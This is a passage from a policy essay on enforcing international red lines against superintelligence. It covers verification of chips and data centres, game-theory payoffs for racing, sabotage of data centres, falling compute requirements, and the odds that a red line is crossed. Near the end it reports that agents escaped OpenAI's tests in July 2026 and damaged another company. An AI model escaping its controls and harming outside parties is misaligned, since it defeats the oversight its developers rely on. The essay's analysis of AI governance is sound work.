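Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and because nobody could verify that rivals had stopped. Scher and colleagues think verification is practical while advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. They accept that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty, and suggest introducing it in stages, starting with transparency.

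### Is fear enough?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a treaty might need hardly any enforcement. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would then be disastrous. Rivals might start a war to stop the project. If the project succeeded, the winner might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat the winner's own armed forces. Even if the winner kept control, the few people in charge would probably have too much power for democracy to survive.

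A country should therefore prefer that nobody races, as in the trust dilemma of game theory. The table shows one country's payoffs, using Katzke and Futerman's illustrative numbers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

Racing is the better choice only if the rival races too. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will also hold back, so verification need not be close to perfect. Katzke and Futerman conclude that once leaders share an awareness of the danger, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". They contrast this with the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

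The result depends on how much leaders think they would gain by winning alone. If the 2 in the table were a 9, a country would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If the 2 were a 12, the country would race whatever its rival did.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government might justify racing to build superintelligence. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider both outcomes equally bad, they will build it. To change their minds, verification would have to bring their estimate of the chance that China will build it below 10%.

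Leaders may also fear defeat more than catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and worry that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. In his speech to the UN, Trump said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." Governments can't rely on fear of catastrophe to enforce a red line while one of the two main governments involved doesn't seem to share that fear.

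### What verification could detect

Scher and colleagues would combine satellite images, records of power use, chip sales and intelligence reports to find large data centres. It is much harder to tell from outside whether a data centre's chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

To tell the difference, inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues hope tamper-resistant features built into the chips will later make some inspections unnecessary. They don't think these features can replace searches for hidden chips, because the owner of a hidden chip could choose not to update its software.

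Existing AI chips would be difficult to find. The lowest estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024 is 10,000, which would be enough for a substantial secret project. New chips would be easier to track, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

Under the draft treaty, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Nobody can hide a large data centre in a day, so refusing or delaying an inspection would gain a violator little time to conceal its chips. But a violator could delete a file or send a copy elsewhere within a day, so inspectors might find the chips without learning what they had been used to train.

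Research is even harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Governments could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. A large secret project would probably attract attention, but a few people working on a new method with ordinary computers might not.

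The draft therefore offers whistleblowers asylum and cancels any contract that forbids them from reporting a violation. These protections could matter as much as the inspections, since a defector revealed the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

Governments may also refuse checks that would reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to prove compliance often exposes military secrets too. Such exposure is hardest to avoid when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike and it is already used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Both conditions are largely true of AI in general.

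Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about a red line against superintelligence, because building it would require the largest data centres and nobody depends on it yet. Countries could also keep their military AI in separate buildings, so inspectors would have no reason to go near it. They acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

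Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could eventually read a developer's code on site and report only whether it followed the rules, so no foreign official would see anything secret. They call this speculative, and both countries would first have to agree that neither had tampered with the inspector.

### What an attack leaves behind

An attack on a data centre destroys chips and buildings, but the researchers keep their knowledge, and copies of the code and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) may exist elsewhere. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. Iran's enriched uranium may also have survived the strikes, but unlike weights, it can't be copied.

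The effect of an attack therefore depends on its timing. During training, an attack costs the developer chips and time, though the developer may be able to resume from a saved copy. Once training is finished, the developer needs only enough chips to run the model, usually far fewer than it took to train. Scher and colleagues want to halt development early for this reason. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use chips as well as how they train models.

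Chips are the hardest part to replace. Most countries would have to buy new ones abroad, just as Syria apparently needed North Korea's help to build its reactor. This is the best reason to think that one strike could have a lasting effect, particularly if other countries then refused to sell replacements. It applies much less to a country that can make its own chips.

### Is repeated sabotage viable?

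Barnett and Scher ask this question but leave it open. They point out that each side might run out of methods as it uses them and its rival improves its defences, which would make MAIM unstable in the long run.

This seems a serious problem for cyber-attacks. A victim that discovers an attack learns which weakness to repair. Suppose the first attack delays a project by a year, and each later one causes half as much delay as the one before. The total delay then never reaches two years, however many attacks follow. But new software and new staff create new weaknesses, so the delays might not shrink that quickly.

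Bombing doesn't have the same limit. Hendrycks and colleagues note that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, so a second strike could work as well as the first if the attacker could find the target. But the developer would have good reason to move to smaller, better-hidden sites, as Iraq did after it lost its reactor in 1981.

Progress in AI makes this easier every year. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by about a factor of three each year, as developers find better training methods. The table illustrates what that rate would mean for a project that needs 10,000 chips today, if the chips themselves stayed the same.

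| Years from now | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,333 |
| 2 | 1,111 |
| 3 | 370 |
| 6 | 14 |

After six years, the project would need fewer than the 16 chips that anyone could own without monitoring under the draft treaty.

The threefold figure is uncertain. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing power needed halves every 5 to 14 months, which means it falls by a factor of about 1.8 to 5.3 each year. At those rates, the project would need between about 70 and 1,700 chips after three years. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, reduced the computing power needed about sevenfold on its own.

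Scher and colleagues would therefore ban both large training runs and research into better training methods and more efficient chips. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But they argue that without the research ban, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those too or give up.

Repeated sabotage therefore looks viable for a few years against projects that need large, visible data centres. It could keep delaying whatever needs the most computing power at the time, but a red line forbids a particular capability, which gets cheaper to develop every year. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades. They expect it to give states a reason to accept inspections, since a country that can prove its projects are harmless is less likely to be attacked. Barnett and Scher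 think MAIM would become more stable if countries monitored each other and dismantled some of their data centres, which would make it more like the international halt they favour. But an attack could make inspections less likely, as happened in Iran.

### Substitutes, stakes and assurance

Developers can also get around limits on training by letting an existing model do more computation each time someone uses it, which improves its answers. Scher and colleagues see early signs that this is making large training runs less important. The draft treaty restricts further training of existing models to 10²³ calculations, but running a model is a normal commercial activity and, like chlorine, has so many lawful uses that an enforcer would struggle to ban it.

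The stakes are at least as high as in the earlier cases. Chemical weapons were useful to Assad in particular battles, and he had other ways to fight. If a government believed that superintelligence would decide which countries remained independent, no ordinary sanction would outweigh the incentive to build it. Rivals who shared that belief would be more willing to enforce the red line, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues expect threats of sabotage to be credible. Two governments that both think their survival is at risk could easily go to war over a data centre whose purpose is unclear.

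Assurance is also harder to provide. Iran wants a guarantee that nobody will attack it if it lets inspectors back in. A country that gives up superintelligence needs a guarantee against attack too, but it also needs to know that no rival is secretly building superintelligence. That second assurance has to cover every country capable of building it, including any that haven't joined a treaty.

### Why one success is not enough

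If the Syrian government carried out another chlorine attack, other countries could still try to stop the next one. But crossing some AI red lines even once might be irreversible, so enforcement can greatly reduce violations and still fail.

Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that someone will cross a red line, and that one act of enforcement cuts this to 10%. This would be a good result by the standards of the earlier cases, about as large as the effect of one fine on American paper mills. The table assumes that what happens in one year doesn't affect the next.

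| Chance of a crossing each year | Average number of crossings in ten years | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 97% |
| 10% | 1 | 65% |
| 10% for three years, then 30% again | 2.4 | 94% |
| 0.5% | 0.05 | 5% |

Cutting the average number of crossings from three to one prevents most of the harm if each crossing does limited damage. But if the first crossing is irreversible, enforcement raises the chance of avoiding it only from 3% to 35%, or to 6% if it brings only a three-year lull.

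To keep the risk that anyone crosses the line within ten years below 5%, the yearly risk has to be at most about 0.5%. If ten countries or companies are capable of crossing it and equally likely to, the yearly risk from each can be only about 0.05%. Nothing in the record of strikes, fines or audits suggests that one punishment could have such a large effect on so many actors.

Stopping projects before they succeed is a more realistic way to reach this level. If someone starts a forbidden project in one year out of ten, enforcers need to stop 19 out of 20 in time.

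### Proof beforehand

Punishment comes too late if crossing a red line does irreversible harm, and there may be nobody left to carry it out. The essay on the OECD's policy site would therefore put the burden of proof on developers, who could not build a model until they had shown that it was safe.

The MIRI draft comes close to this. It treats anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are doing. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the restrictions after researchers had solved safety problems for years and agreed on which methods work.

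The first atomic test, in 1945, is a precedent for asking for proof of safety first. Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would accept a risk of no more than three in a million. The test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that.

Nobody can do a comparable calculation for advanced AI. Scher and colleagues admit that they don't know how much training would make a model dangerous, so they chose a low limit. A strict demand for proof could therefore amount to a ban for many years, during which the world would go without any benefits more capable AI might have brought. A developer might also prove a model safe and then change it or give it new tools. Hendrycks and colleagues think that controlling self-improving AI systems would take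 continual supervision, because no single test could cover every way they might fail.

A requirement for proof also has to be enforced, since a developer may ignore it. But that violation comes before any irreversible harm, so punishment is still useful.

### What punishment can still do

Penalties can deter people from preparing to cross the line. Suppose success would be worth 100 to a government and an attempt costs it 10. If enforcers can only stop the project, the government will try unless it thinks the chance of being stopped is above 90%. If they also impose a penalty of 40 when they stop it, a chance above 64% is enough to deter it. For a developer in a country that imports its chips, the penalty could be the loss of future supplies.

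Penalties can also deal with early breaches that do little harm in themselves, such as hiding chips, exceeding a training limit or turning inspectors away. Enforcers can punish these more than once and learn from their own mistakes. The escape of agents from OpenAI's tests in July 2026 was a breach of this kind. The agents did real damage to another company, but OpenAI could still stop the tests and strengthen its controls.

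Early breaches would be frequent enough for enforcers to build a reputation by acting on them, which they couldn't do if they waited for a catastrophe. Governments could also make AI companies on their own territory report regularly on their chips and training runs, as the paper mills had to report their pollution. They would find it much harder to make other governments report.

Penalties would have to rise with the seriousness of the breach, as Stigler recommended for ordinary crimes. The MIRI draft allows for this by starting with complaints and sanctions.

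This approach works only if the limit is well below the point where the danger begins. If a model had to use 100 times the permitted computing power to be dangerous, enforcers would have time to respond to a small breach. But if the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls threefold a year, that margin disappears in a little over four years. Governments would then have to keep lowering the limit or stop the research that makes training more efficient, and they would have to enforce either measure for as long as the danger lasted.
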